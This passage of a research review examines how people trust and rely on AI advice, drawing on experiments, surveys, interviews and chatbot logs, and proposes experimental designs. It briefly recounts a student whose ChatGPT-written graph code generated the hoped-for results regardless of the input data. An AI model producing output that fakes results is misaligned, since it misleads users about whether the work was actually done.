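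Even the general trait may be partly a belief about reliability, since one statement in the propensity questionnaire was "Technology is reliable." A doctor who agrees with it, and so expects a new diagnostic tool to work, is reasoning from her experience of other machines. That experience may be poor evidence about this tool, but her reasoning supports the psychological account only if she gives the experience more weight than it deserves.

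Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier work in which people's propensity to trust did not predict their reliance. In an earlier study by Küper and Krämer, members of the public matched paintings to art periods. Propensity to trust mattered there, but so did the two other attitudes to technology in the table, which had no significant effect among the dermatologists. Küper and colleagues suggest that experts judge advice by what they know of their field, while laypeople have to judge it by what they think of technology.

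Need for cognition made no detectable difference in this study, although it was associated with better resistance to wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. Perhaps this was because the AI gave a rating without reasons, which left little to think about for doctors who enjoy thinking. Doctors who were confident in their first answer moved less towards the advice, but their confidence did not change how strongly trust was related to reliance.

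### Experience without greater accuracy

More experienced doctors trusted the AI less and followed it less, and lower trust accounted for only part of the difference in how much they followed it. There is little sign that greater skill justified their lower reliance. Doctors with more than five years of experience were right on 64.1% of the images before they saw the advice, and the others on 63.5%. Given how widely individual scores varied, a true advantage of more than about three points is unlikely. The experienced doctors were also surer of their first answers, judging by how close to the ends of the scale they set the slider.

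The older doctors were more confident and relied less on the AI, but they were hardly any more accurate, which looks like overconfidence in their own skill. This is some of the study's better evidence for the psychological account, because the researchers measured how good the doctors were. However, the doctors saw only photographs. In a clinic they can feel the lesion and ask the patient how long it has been there, and experience may help far more with that. An older doctor may be justified in her confidence at work and have carried it over to a task where it didn't apply.

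### Does stated trust predict behaviour?

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger relation between trust and reliance in a study of fact-checking. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and four of its eight verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict, and then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

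Afterwards they rated their trust in the AI. These ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they had used its verdicts, so trust accounted for 18% of the variation in use. If we picked two participants at random, the more trusting one would have used more of the verdicts about 64% of the time, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. The figure would be 50% if trust and use were unrelated, and about 58% with the dermatologists' correlation of 0.24.

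The positive correlation conflicts with other figures in the paper, though. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups, who saw different kinds of explanation or none, and they report that trust and use of the verdicts were negatively correlated within every group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three negative correlations could combine into a positive one only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and use, and the researchers found no significant difference in either. At least one set of figures must be wrong. The three group correlations average −0.29, the same as the reported correlation between trust and use of the documents, so perhaps they belong to that result.

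Even if 0.425 is correct, it doesn't show that trust made people follow the AI. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to checking. Another said the AI seemed less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the evidence, which suggests that checking led to distrust. Since half of the verdicts were wrong, anyone who read the documents carefully had reason to distrust the AI.

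It is also unclear what the questionnaire measured, because it covered people's intentions as well as their beliefs about the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), which includes a later version of the study, interprets the same scale as essentially a measure of "subjective reliance". On that interpretation, 0.425 is the correlation between how much people say they rely on the AI and how much they do, and it seems rather low.

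### A model built from users' ratings

Some researchers use only questionnaires to study every step from a system's qualities to people's reliance on it. Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, surveyed 345 university-educated adults who already used such systems. Participants rated their system's accuracy, timeliness, ease of use, reliability and responsiveness, as well as the effort it took and how much it improved their performance. They also reported how much they trusted it and whether they intended to rely on it.

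Rehman fitted a model in which these ratings influence one another in a fixed order. The coefficients are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on one rating scored half a standard deviation higher on the next, with the other variables in the model held constant.

| From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and timeliness | Reliability | 0.53 |
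| Accuracy and timeliness | Responsiveness | 0.49 |
| Ease of use | Low expected effort | 0.61 |
| Ease of use | Expected performance | 0.64 |
| Reliability | Trust | 0.32 |
| Responsiveness | Trust | 0.28 |
| Low expected effort | Trust | 0.19 |
| Expected performance | Trust | 0.41 |
| Trust | Intention to rely | 0.71 |

In this model, accuracy and timeliness affect trust only through users' evaluations of the system. Multiplying along each chain and adding the results gives their total effect on the intention to rely:

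(0.53 × 0.32 + 0.49 × 0.28) × 0.71 ≈ 0.22

The same calculation for ease of use gives 0.27. This would count against the reliability account if it showed that convenience mattered more than accuracy, but the comparison depends on which paths Rehman included in the model. The model has no path from accuracy to expected performance, the strongest predictor of trust, although people presumably expect an accurate system to improve their results. The simple correlations with the intention to rely are almost the same, 0.49 for accuracy and timeliness and 0.46 for ease of use.

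In a further analysis, each of the four evaluations was related to the intention to rely on the system, both directly and through trust. Expected performance had a direct effect of 0.25 and an indirect effect, through trust, of 0.21. So people's judgements of what a system can do seem to matter even apart from how much they trust it, as the reliability account predicts.

But the study measured "accuracy" only as users perceived it. It didn't check how often their systems were right, so it can't show whether perceived reliability follows actual reliability. It also measured intention to rely on a system rather than behaviour, and people who intend to rely on a system may still reject its advice when a decision matters. Every rating came from one questionnaire, completed at one time. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on everything, and someone who already relies on it may justify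 the habit by calling it accurate. Rehman found no sign that a general tendency of this kind dominated the answers, but acknowledges that the design can't establish cause and effect.

### Biases as mediators

If biases explain reliance, researchers should be able to measure them and test them as mediators, but they rarely try. One exception is *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Roos, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Turku. Roos randomly assigned 163 people to receive either no AI advice or one of four versions of it. The versions differed in how forcefully the AI recommended an option and how fully it explained itself. Roos concludes that automation bias and algorithm aversion mediated the effect of the advice on appropriate reliance.

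The results don't support this. The version of the advice had no significant effect on automation bias (*p* = 0.42) or algorithm aversion (*p* = 0.28), so there is no evidence of a path *a* for either. The version did affect anchoring, but anchoring had no significant effect on appropriate reliance.

The two biases predicted appropriate reliance extremely well, and together with anchoring and the version of the advice they explained 82% of its variation. But more of either bias meant less appropriate reliance by definition, because Roos counted accepting wrong advice as automation bias, rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion, and doing neither as appropriate reliance. The analysis also included the 34 people who got no advice and so had nothing to rely on.

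A real test needs a measure of the bias that doesn't come from the decisions it is supposed to explain. Warren and colleagues obtained one by recording which documents people opened. Of the participants who got no explanation from the AI, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Since the researchers assigned the explanations at random, this is good evidence that explanations made people check less. If automation bias comes from saving effort, people who check less should follow more wrong verdicts. Yet the groups with explanations followed 32% and 39% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 36% in the group without, and the differences were not significant. Perhaps checking mattered less than the heuristic account implies. Or the explanations may have helped people spot mistakes without opening the documents, and this direct benefit may have cancelled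 out the indirect harm from checking less.

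## Interviews and records of everyday use

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the task and showed people the AI's advice, but in everyday life people decide whether to ask an AI. Interviews record the reasons they give for that decision, and saved conversations with chatbots record part of what they do.

### The reasons people give

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, interviewed people at six academic medical centres about a planned calculator. It would predict how long a patient with advanced heart failure would survive after receiving an implanted heart pump. They analysed 38 of their 40 interviews, covering 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators.

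Patients and physicians talked mostly about whether the predictions would be right. Some physicians wanted an accuracy of about 70%, and others wanted 90% or more. Some wanted higher accuracy for life-or-death decisions than for managing complications after surgery. One physician said, "if it works well then it works well," and neither group asked to understand the calculator's mathematics.

The physicians cared more about the training data. They pointed out that a model trained on patients with older pumps might be wrong about patients with the current one. One said that survival at their clinic had risen from 75% to the low 90s after the team changed how it managed patients, so data from other hospitals could be misleading. These are good concerns by the standard of the decision rule, because they are about the calculator's accuracy for the patient at hand and not just its overall record.

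Endorsement by others came up less often. Physicians said they would look for studies in reputable journals and ask what colleagues thought, and patients said they would rely on their clinical team's opinion. This also fits the reliability account if people take endorsement as a sign of accuracy. Only a minority gave reasons that a better track record could not address. Some patients put more trust in faith and prayer, and one distrusted predictions of any kind because his doctors had not foreseen his setbacks.

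The interviews therefore support the reliability account as a description of the reasons people give, but they are much weaker evidence about what causes reliance. The calculator was still in development, so the answers were hypothetical, and participants did not clearly separate how much they would trust it from how much they should. The interviewers also asked specifically about accuracy, which probably made people mention it more. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a synthesis of interview studies, identified worries about technical limits and reliability in 11 studies and about privacy in 13. People may also not know why they rely on something. For example, a doctor who follows software because she is overworked might sincerely say she follows it because it is accurate.

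Other interviews had mixed results. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 14 of 20 patients and 10 of 11 health professionals named validity as a condition of trust, while 8 of the patients said they would trust the tool if their doctor did. For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 adolescents, caregivers, clinicians and developers about software that infers a person's mental state from phones and wearable devices. They found that agreement with what people already believed mattered about as much as proof. Accuracy and validation came up in 19 interviews, agreement with the person's own beliefs and experience in 17, and agreement with other trusted sources in 22.

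Rai and colleagues warn that this could be confirmation bias, but it may be sensible for the adolescents. A teenager whose phone reports that she is sad when she isn't has good evidence that the software is wrong. But a clinician who accepts only the outputs that match her own impression will reject the software whenever it detects something she missed. Agreement with trusted sources is also partly a test of accuracy, since some people meant by this that they would get a second opinion from a doctor.

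### Trusting the teacher and asking the chatbot

People's reasons for trusting a source may differ from their reasons for using it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of short answers, one by a person and one by an AI, to questions about electrical engineering. Some of the answers were wrong. The students saw the answers first without source labels, then with labels that were either correct or swapped, and thought aloud as they chose.

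Students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but said they turned to AI more often. They were afraid of looking incompetent to another person or didn't want to bother anyone, and they could use AI privately at any time. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at 2 a.m. Another said, "I use it way more than I probably should," despite knowing that it made mistakes.

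Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on access and social cost. With only eight students, the study can't show how common this is. It also used students' own accounts of their habits, which mostly described asking an AI rather than acting on its answers. A student who puts every question to a chatbot and then checks the answers in a textbook relies on it little despite using it often. The students' choices between the paired answers would have measured reliance more directly, but the paper gives no figures for them.

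A much larger survey found a similar gap. UTS Education Express' *genai vs teachers who do students trust for feedback* (2025) reports that half of 6,960 students had asked AI for feedback, and that these students considered their teachers' feedback far more trustworthy. They found the two about equally helpful, at 84% for AI and 82% for teachers, according to Open Forum's *How students use*. Claire Labs' *Comparing GenAI and teacher feedback* summarises a paper on the survey by Henderson and colleagues, who found that students valued AI feedback partly because it was easy to get and felt less risky than asking a teacher. But students who didn't use AI for feedback most often said this was because they doubted its quality and trustworthiness.

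### Why convenience is not a bias

Suppose a student is stuck on a homework problem worth 10 points. Her own guess would be right 40% of the time, while a chatbot would lead her to the right answer 80% of the time and a teaching assistant 95% of the time. At 2 a.m. the teaching assistant is asleep, so she can only guess or ask the chatbot, and asking gains her 4 points on average. During office hours, the teaching assistant would gain her only 1.5 points more than the chatbot on average. If she would rather give up those 1.5 points than cross the campus and admit her confusion, she should ask the chatbot.

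She has judged both sources correctly and has a good reason to use the less accurate one. Reliability alone doesn't explain her choice, because she might choose differently if the assistant were easier to reach, even if neither source became more accurate. But she isn't biased either. The psychological account covers circumstances as well as biases, so the effects of access and social discomfort support it without showing that people reason badly.

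Her fear of embarrassment could still be misplaced if teaching assistants think no less of students who ask for help, but that would be a mistake about people, not about AI. The student who used AI more than he thought he should is more likely to have been irrational, since he seems to have acted against his own judgement.

Refusing to use AI can also put people at a disadvantage. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students, all but one of whom used language models. Thirty-five mentioned that the models made things up. Twenty-nine justified using them anyway by citing efficiency, and 17 cited their institutions' demands. Viana and colleagues interpret this use as compliance under pressure.

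Much of what the students did nevertheless fits the reliability account. Thirty-one checked the chatbot's answers against other sources, and 22 stopped using it for particular tasks. One stopped asking it for research papers because weeding out the invented ones took as long as finding real ones. Someone who stops using a chatbot only for the tasks where it fails is responding to its reliability, even if she says she distrusts it.

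Using AI can also weaken a user's skills. One student had ChatGPT write so much statistical code that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. As a user's skill declines, following the AI becomes the better choice in more cases, although the user might have been better off keeping the skill.

Concern about how others see them can also make people rely on AI less. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a researcher hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that a personnel specialist would evaluate their work and could offer the best of them better-paid contracts. The researcher randomly varied whether the specialist could see how much a worker relied on the AI. Workers used the AI less when the specialist could see this, and their performance suffered. They feared that relying on it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own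 judgement.

This is stronger evidence than the interviews because the researcher directly changed the social penalty for relying on AI. The AI's reliability can't explain the difference between the groups. But the workers may have been acting sensibly if evaluators do think less of people who rely on AI.

### What users do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 replies that people typed after a chatbot answered them. The replies came from 98,007 conversations that users had either shared publicly or agreed to let researchers collect. Of these replies, 368,644 responded to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. A language model labelled each of these as *checking* (asking for evidence or confirmation), *challenging* (disputing the answer) or *accepting* (carrying on without doing either).

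Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these replies, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when the user had started by asking for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than for help with writing (5.2%). This may be because faulty code fails visibly, while a draft letter contains few facts to dispute.

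The table shows how features of an AI's answer were related to the user's next reply. For example, if there were 10 checks for every 70 acceptances when answers expressed no uncertainty, a ratio of 1.10 would mean 11 checks for every 70 acceptances when they did.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
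| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mention of research, reports or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Biswas and Lin adjusted for the opening topic, the length of the answer, the chatbot and other factors, although they adjusted less finely for the chatbot in the row on web addresses. Most features were associated with more checking and challenging of answers. The estimate was too uncertain to show whether confidence was related to checking.

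These ratios don't show that the features made people doubt the answers, because the doubt may have come first. A user who is already suspicious may ask for a source, receive a link and then dispute its contents.

Users also seldom had a link to open, as only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address in the saved records. Far more, 31.9%, seemed to invoke research, reports, experts or some other authority, although a small manual check suggests that about a third of these were false detections. A chatbot can easily mention an unnamed report even when its answer is wrong, so the mention by itself is a poor cue to accuracy.

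The labels are imperfect too. One person reviewed 200 replies with each label and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed. A user who looked up the answer elsewhere and then carried on, or who silently decided to ignore it, would count as accepting it.

Above all, Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were correct, so we can't tell from the 71.3% whether people relied on the chatbots too much. If 20% of the answers were wrong, users could have questioned all of those or none of them and still have questioned 28.7% of all answers.

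### Everyday use and the laboratory

People don't claim to check all of a chatbot's answers, which may help explain why students said they checked answers while laboratory participants followed most of the wrong ones they were given. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they never verified a chatbot's answers, while others said they did so when a mistake would matter or an answer looked odd. Checking selectively is a sensible way to save effort, and it fits with the puzzle experiment in which people with rewards and feedback rejected more wrong advice. But an answer can be wrong without looking odd. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments gave the wrong answers that people find most tempting, so someone who checked only strange answers would have missed many of the errors.

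The interviews about medical tools are consistent with the survey experiment in which an AI's performance influenced patients' hypothetical choices most. But both recorded stated preferences. The dermatologists' stated trust was only weakly related to how they used advice, so what people say in an interview may be a poor guide to what they do in a clinic.

Expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance in experiments, but in the saved conversations users checked answers containing them only slightly more often. Users may discount uncertain answers without replying to them. Or the expressions may be too common to be informative, since Biswas and Lin detected them in 62% of answers from the chatbot Grok.

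Experiments and everyday use also differ in who chooses the questions. In the puzzle experiments, the researchers made the chatbot wrong about half the time. In everyday use, people can stop asking about subjects that a chatbot has handled badly. The answers they get are therefore probably right more often, and accepting most of them may be reasonable. Experiments that assign the questions prevent this selectivity and may make people look less discerning than they are.

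But people can avoid using a chatbot for subjects it handles badly only if they notice its mistakes. The student who forgot how to set up a table once accepted a graph from ChatGPT and discovered the problem only when the graph stayed the same no matter what data the student entered. The code had been generating the results the student hoped to see. If the student had never changed the data, ChatGPT would have seemed good at making graphs.

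## How to test a proposed bias against the reliability account

An experiment can separate the two accounts if it controls the AI's accuracy, what people learn about that accuracy, and the proposed bias. For example, suppose we suspect that anchoring makes people follow a diagnostic AI too often, because they see its verdict before they have formed an opinion. We recruit people who can sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious with about 70% accuracy, and give them an AI's verdicts as advice.

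### Building the experiment

We begin by randomly giving half of the participants an AI that is right 85% of the time and the other half one that is right 60% of the time. The difference in reliance between the groups is the effect of reliability, and we can compare the effect of the bias with it. Both groups must do the same task. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each task had its own level of accuracy, so we can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the task.

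Participants then need enough feedback to learn how good their AI is. Suppose they start with a belief equivalent to having seen eight successes and two failures, like the imaginary chatbot user in the film-trivia example. After six typical cases, a Bayesian participant would estimate the better AI's accuracy at about 82% and the worse one's at about 73%. Both figures are above her own accuracy of 70%, so she should follow whichever AI she has. After 40 cases, the estimates would be 84% and 64%, and she should stop following the worse one. If we measured reliance after six cases, we could mistake reasonable ignorance for bias.

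We also have to ask people what they believe. On a random third of the cases, after the advice appears but before the final decision, we ask participants how many out of 100 moles like this one the AI would get right, and how many they would get right alone. They can answer both questions without committing to a diagnosis of this mole. Asking on only some cases lets us check whether the questions themselves change behaviour, since thinking about the AI's error rate may make people more careful.

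Payment gives participants a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a participant says the AI has a 70% chance of being right about a mole. The computer draws a random number from 0 to 100. When the number is below 70, she wins a dollar if the AI is right about that mole. When it is higher, say 80, she gets a lottery ticket with an 80% chance of winning a dollar. By her own estimate, exaggerating can only lower her chance of winning. If she believes 70% but says 90%, a draw of 80 gives her a bet on the AI, which she thinks has a 70% chance of winning, instead of the ticket with an 80% chance. We can pay for her estimate of her own accuracy in the same way, using a similar mole that she later judges alone.

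Next we randomise the proposed bias. The obvious way is to make half of the participants answer before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that this may make people anchor on their own first guess instead, and that many real decisions don't begin with one. It also makes people examine the mole before the advice arrives. We therefore need three groups:

- One group sees the mole and the AI's verdict together.
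- One group looks at the mole for 15 seconds before the verdict appears.
- One group does the same but has to enter an answer before the verdict appears.

If everyone has the same total time, comparing the first two groups shows the effect of seeing the advice early, and comparing the last two shows the effect of committing to an answer. We count how often the final answer agrees with the AI's, rather than how often people change their minds, because only one group gives a first answer. Some final answers would have agreed with the AI's even without advice, but random assignment makes the share of these the same in each group, on average.

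Each participant should see only one AI and one sequence of events. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. A participant who switched groups halfway through might carry over such habits.

Finally, we pay for correct decisions, with the same reward for spotting a melanoma as for clearing a harmless mole. Payment makes people less likely to follow the AI just because they don't care about the result. Equal rewards also give them no reason to prefer one kind of error, unlike a doctor who is afraid of missing a cancer. To stop people from hedging between their stated beliefs and their decisions, we can pay for just one answer, chosen at random at the end. Some participants may still decide that a few cents isn't worth the effort of checking,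 which we could measure by randomly varying the reward.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts now make different predictions about what happens when people see the advice early.

| Explanation | Beliefs about the AI's and one's own accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Agreement if beliefs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and reasonable beliefs suffice | Change only as far as the evidence warrants | Follows beliefs | No change |
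| The bias distorts perception | Change further than the evidence warrants | Follows beliefs | No change |
| The bias acts directly | No change | Changes | Changes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the change in beliefs is reasonable, so we need a Bayesian benchmark to tell them apart. This is easier with a manipulation that carries no information about accuracy, such as changing the order in which a screen shows a photograph and a verdict. An endorsement by a hospital might be evidence of accuracy.

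A bias can also do both, raising people's opinion of the AI a little and making them follow it more than that opinion justifies. The useful question is then how much of the extra agreement comes from each effect.

Traits fit into the same scheme, although researchers can't randomise them. In Biswas and colleagues' study, participants' initial estimates of the AI's accuracy were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. This trait therefore seems to affect reliance at least partly through beliefs about the AI's accuracy. We can't call those beliefs distorted, because the participants hadn't yet seen the AI do the task.

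### Why measuring beliefs is not enough

An effect that remains after adjusting statistically for people's stated beliefs about the AI's reliability is not necessarily direct. People's answers are noisy, and that noise can make a bias appear to have a direct effect when it has none.

Suppose that early advice raises people's real opinion of the AI by 10 points, and that each point makes them agree with it one percentage point more often. If the advice has no other effect, agreement rises by 10 percentage points, all because of the change in opinion. Now suppose that half of the variation in stated opinion within each group is noise, because people round their answers or click carelessly. Each point of stated opinion will then go with only half a percentage point more agreement. Adjusting for stated opinion therefore removes only 5 of the 10 points, and the other 5 look like a direct effect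 of the bias.

Such noise may explain the extra reliance among the more trusting participants in Biswas and colleagues' study. Another problem is that unmeasured factors, such as the self-doubt in the mediation example, can also affect both belief and behaviour.

Sensitivity analysis works for noise as well as for unmeasured influences. In the example, the direct effect disappears if half of the variation in stated beliefs is noise. Researchers can estimate the noise by asking the same question twice. If only a tenth of the variation were noise, most of the apparent direct effect would remain.

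It is better to randomise beliefs too, which we can do by drawing each participant's practice cases at random. The AI that is 60% accurate will be right on 24 out of 40 cases on average, but about one participant in four will see it get 20 or fewer right, or 28 or more. Participants who see more correct answers should think better of the same AI. Because chance determines what each participant sees, comparing these participants with the others shows how much beliefs affect behaviour, without distortion from differences in personality or skill.

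Suppose these comparisons show that thinking the AI 10 points more accurate makes people agree with it 6 percentage points more often. If early advice raises their estimate of its accuracy by 5 points, agreement should rise by 3 percentage points. If agreement rises by 8 instead, the other 5 are probably a direct effect of the early advice. This assumes that a lucky record changes behaviour only by changing beliefs, and that a one-point change in estimated accuracy has the same effect on agreement whatever caused it. Biswas and colleagues placed the AI's errors at random within each task, so some participants saw more errors early on than others, and their data may already allow a rough version of this test.

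Another test is to hold participants' beliefs about accuracy fixed. We tell a random half of the participants how often they and the AI have been right on each kind of mole, and check from their answers that they believe it. An effect that works by distorting beliefs should disappear in this half, while a direct effect should remain. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly varied the stated accuracy of advice on paintings, with 103 to 147 people in each group, but not to isolate a direct effect.

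### Separating discrimination from readiness to follow

A change in how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they have become better at judging it. Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives a separate measure for each. It uses the *z* value of a rate, which is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve that leaves that share of the curve below it. For example, *z* is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The measures are

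*d′* = *z*(rate of following right advice) − *z*(rate of following wrong advice)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(rate of following right advice) + *z*(rate of following wrong advice)]

*d′* measures how well people discriminate between right and wrong advice. It is zero if they follow both equally often. *c* measures their reluctance to follow advice. It is negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

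In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people who consulted a chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The *z* values are 1.45 and 0.83, so *d′* is 0.62 and *c* is −1.14. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study switched to right advice in 10.0% of cases and to wrong advice in 14.4%, which gives a *d′* of −0.22 and a *c* of +1.17. Both groups were poor at telling good advice from bad. A *d′* of 0.62 means that a person shown one right and one wrong piece of advice would pick the right one about 67% of the time. But the puzzle solvers had a strong bias towards accepting advice, while the dermatologists were about as strongly biased towards rejecting it.

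These figures only illustrate the measures. The dermatologists' rates cover cases where the advice could change whether their first answer was right, while the puzzle solvers gave no first answer. The tasks were also very different. The dermatologists' negative *d′* may come from the scoring cut-offs.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison. It combines ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, online reviews and other matters. When people's own opinion differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. The paper compares this with a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where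 it was wrong.

| Who decides when the first person and the AI disagree | Sided with right AI | Sided with wrong AI | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| A second person who hasn't seen it | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Berger and colleagues attribute its advantage to people's poor discrimination and their reluctance to take advice. On these averages, reluctance seems to account for nearly all of the advantage, because people who answered without seeing the advice separated right from wrong advice about as well as people who had considered it.

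Reluctance isn't always a mistake, and the best value of *c* is seldom zero. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the standard theory puts it at

best *c* = ln(number of cases where the advice is wrong / number where it is right) / *d′*

In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. With a *d′* of 0.43, the best *c* is ln(13/21) / 0.43, or about −1.1. People with that *c* would follow most advice, right or wrong, and be correct in about 63% of disagreements. Participants were actually correct in about 52%, and would have been correct in 62% if they had always followed the AI. So people this poor at telling right advice from wrong could hardly do better than follow the AI every time. Whether their reluctance to follow the AI was a bias depends on whether they could have known how good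 it was.

In our experiment, anchoring on the AI's verdict should lower *c* but barely change *d′*. If early advice instead makes people stop examining the moles, *d′* should fall as well. We should calculate both measures for each participant, because pooling people who differ in their readiness to follow tends to understate discrimination. However, a participant who follows all 20 of the right verdicts has a rate of 100%, which has an infinite *z* value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses *d′* to measure how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding half a case to the count and one case to the total. The rate then becomes 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

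*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how a randomised design can separate effects on *c* from effects on *d′*. It asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some got no help, some got recommendations in one of three designs from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The three designs with recommendations lowered *c* by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no help, but didn't significantly change *d′*. The tools alone had no significant effect on either.

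Here *c* measures how much evidence people needed before they said a theme was present, not their readiness to follow the AI. People without recommendations were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias was towards neutral. It would be a bias only if it took people further from the best threshold, and their judgements were about as good overall with recommendations as without.

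### Experiments that force people to think

Some researchers already manipulate a proposed mechanism directly. If people follow wrong advice because they accept it without thinking, making them think should reduce overreliance. *Cognitive forcing functions* are procedures intended to do this, such as making people wait for the advice or commit to an answer before they see it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

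Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such procedures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The procedures helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, more than others. That is surprising if overreliance comes from a lack of thought, because people who dislike thinking should gain most from having to do it. Perhaps the procedures gave everyone a chance to think, but mainly those who enjoy thinking took it.

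Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) studied how biased AI recommendations influenced 373 people's judgements about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce that influence, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. This is weak evidence against the mechanism unless the procedures made people think harder, so researchers should record whether participants looked at more of the evidence.

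*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a subtler method in two studies, with 264 and 210 people. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in short texts. An AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a full one, or a partial one that left some of the work to the user. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full explanations. If making people do some of the work mattered most, partial explanations should have reduced these errors the most. Full explanations probably helped more because they made the suggestions easier to check. This agrees with five studies of 731 people, also described in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem, as we would expect if automation bias comes from saving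 effort.

A drop in overreliance can still mislead, because someone who rejects all advice never follows wrong advice. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in *d′* or *c* across 16 sets of conditions in which an AI explained its verdicts. Schoeffer and colleagues warn of the reverse mistake, which is to credit a procedure with improving people's judgement when it raises accuracy only because people follow a good AI more often. Forcing experiments should therefore report how often people follow right advice as well as wrong advice.

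Warnings are also useful manipulations, especially when the wording changes but the information doesn't. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment, set in a medical context, in which people learned what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong. Wording that emphasised the risk of error made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions than wording that emphasised accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time is wrong 20% of the time, so an ideal reasoner would treat the two descriptions alike. To find out whether the wording changes people's beliefs about reliability, researchers could ask both groups how often they expect the AI to be right. If the answers differ, at least part of the effect occurs at the belief link.

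### Comparing models on new choices

Researchers can also write each account as a formula and test how well it predicts decisions. A simple version is

log odds of following the AI = *k* × (believed accuracy of the AI − believed accuracy of oneself) + *bias*

where *k* is how sharply choices respond to beliefs. If beliefs suffice, the *bias* term should be the same in all three of our groups. If anchoring acts directly, it should be higher for people who see the advice early. A stricter version of the reliability account replaces stated beliefs with those that a Bayesian would have after the same feedback.

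The model with an extra term for each group will always fit the existing data at least as well as the one without, even if the term captures only noise. The fair test is to estimate both models from, say, 80% of the participants and use them to predict the choices of the rest. A common score is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each choice. A model scores −0.36 for a choice to which it gave a 70% chance and −4.6 for one to which it gave 1%, so confident wrong predictions lower its score sharply. Guo and colleagues used a similar split when they estimated the lower bound on their rational benchmark.

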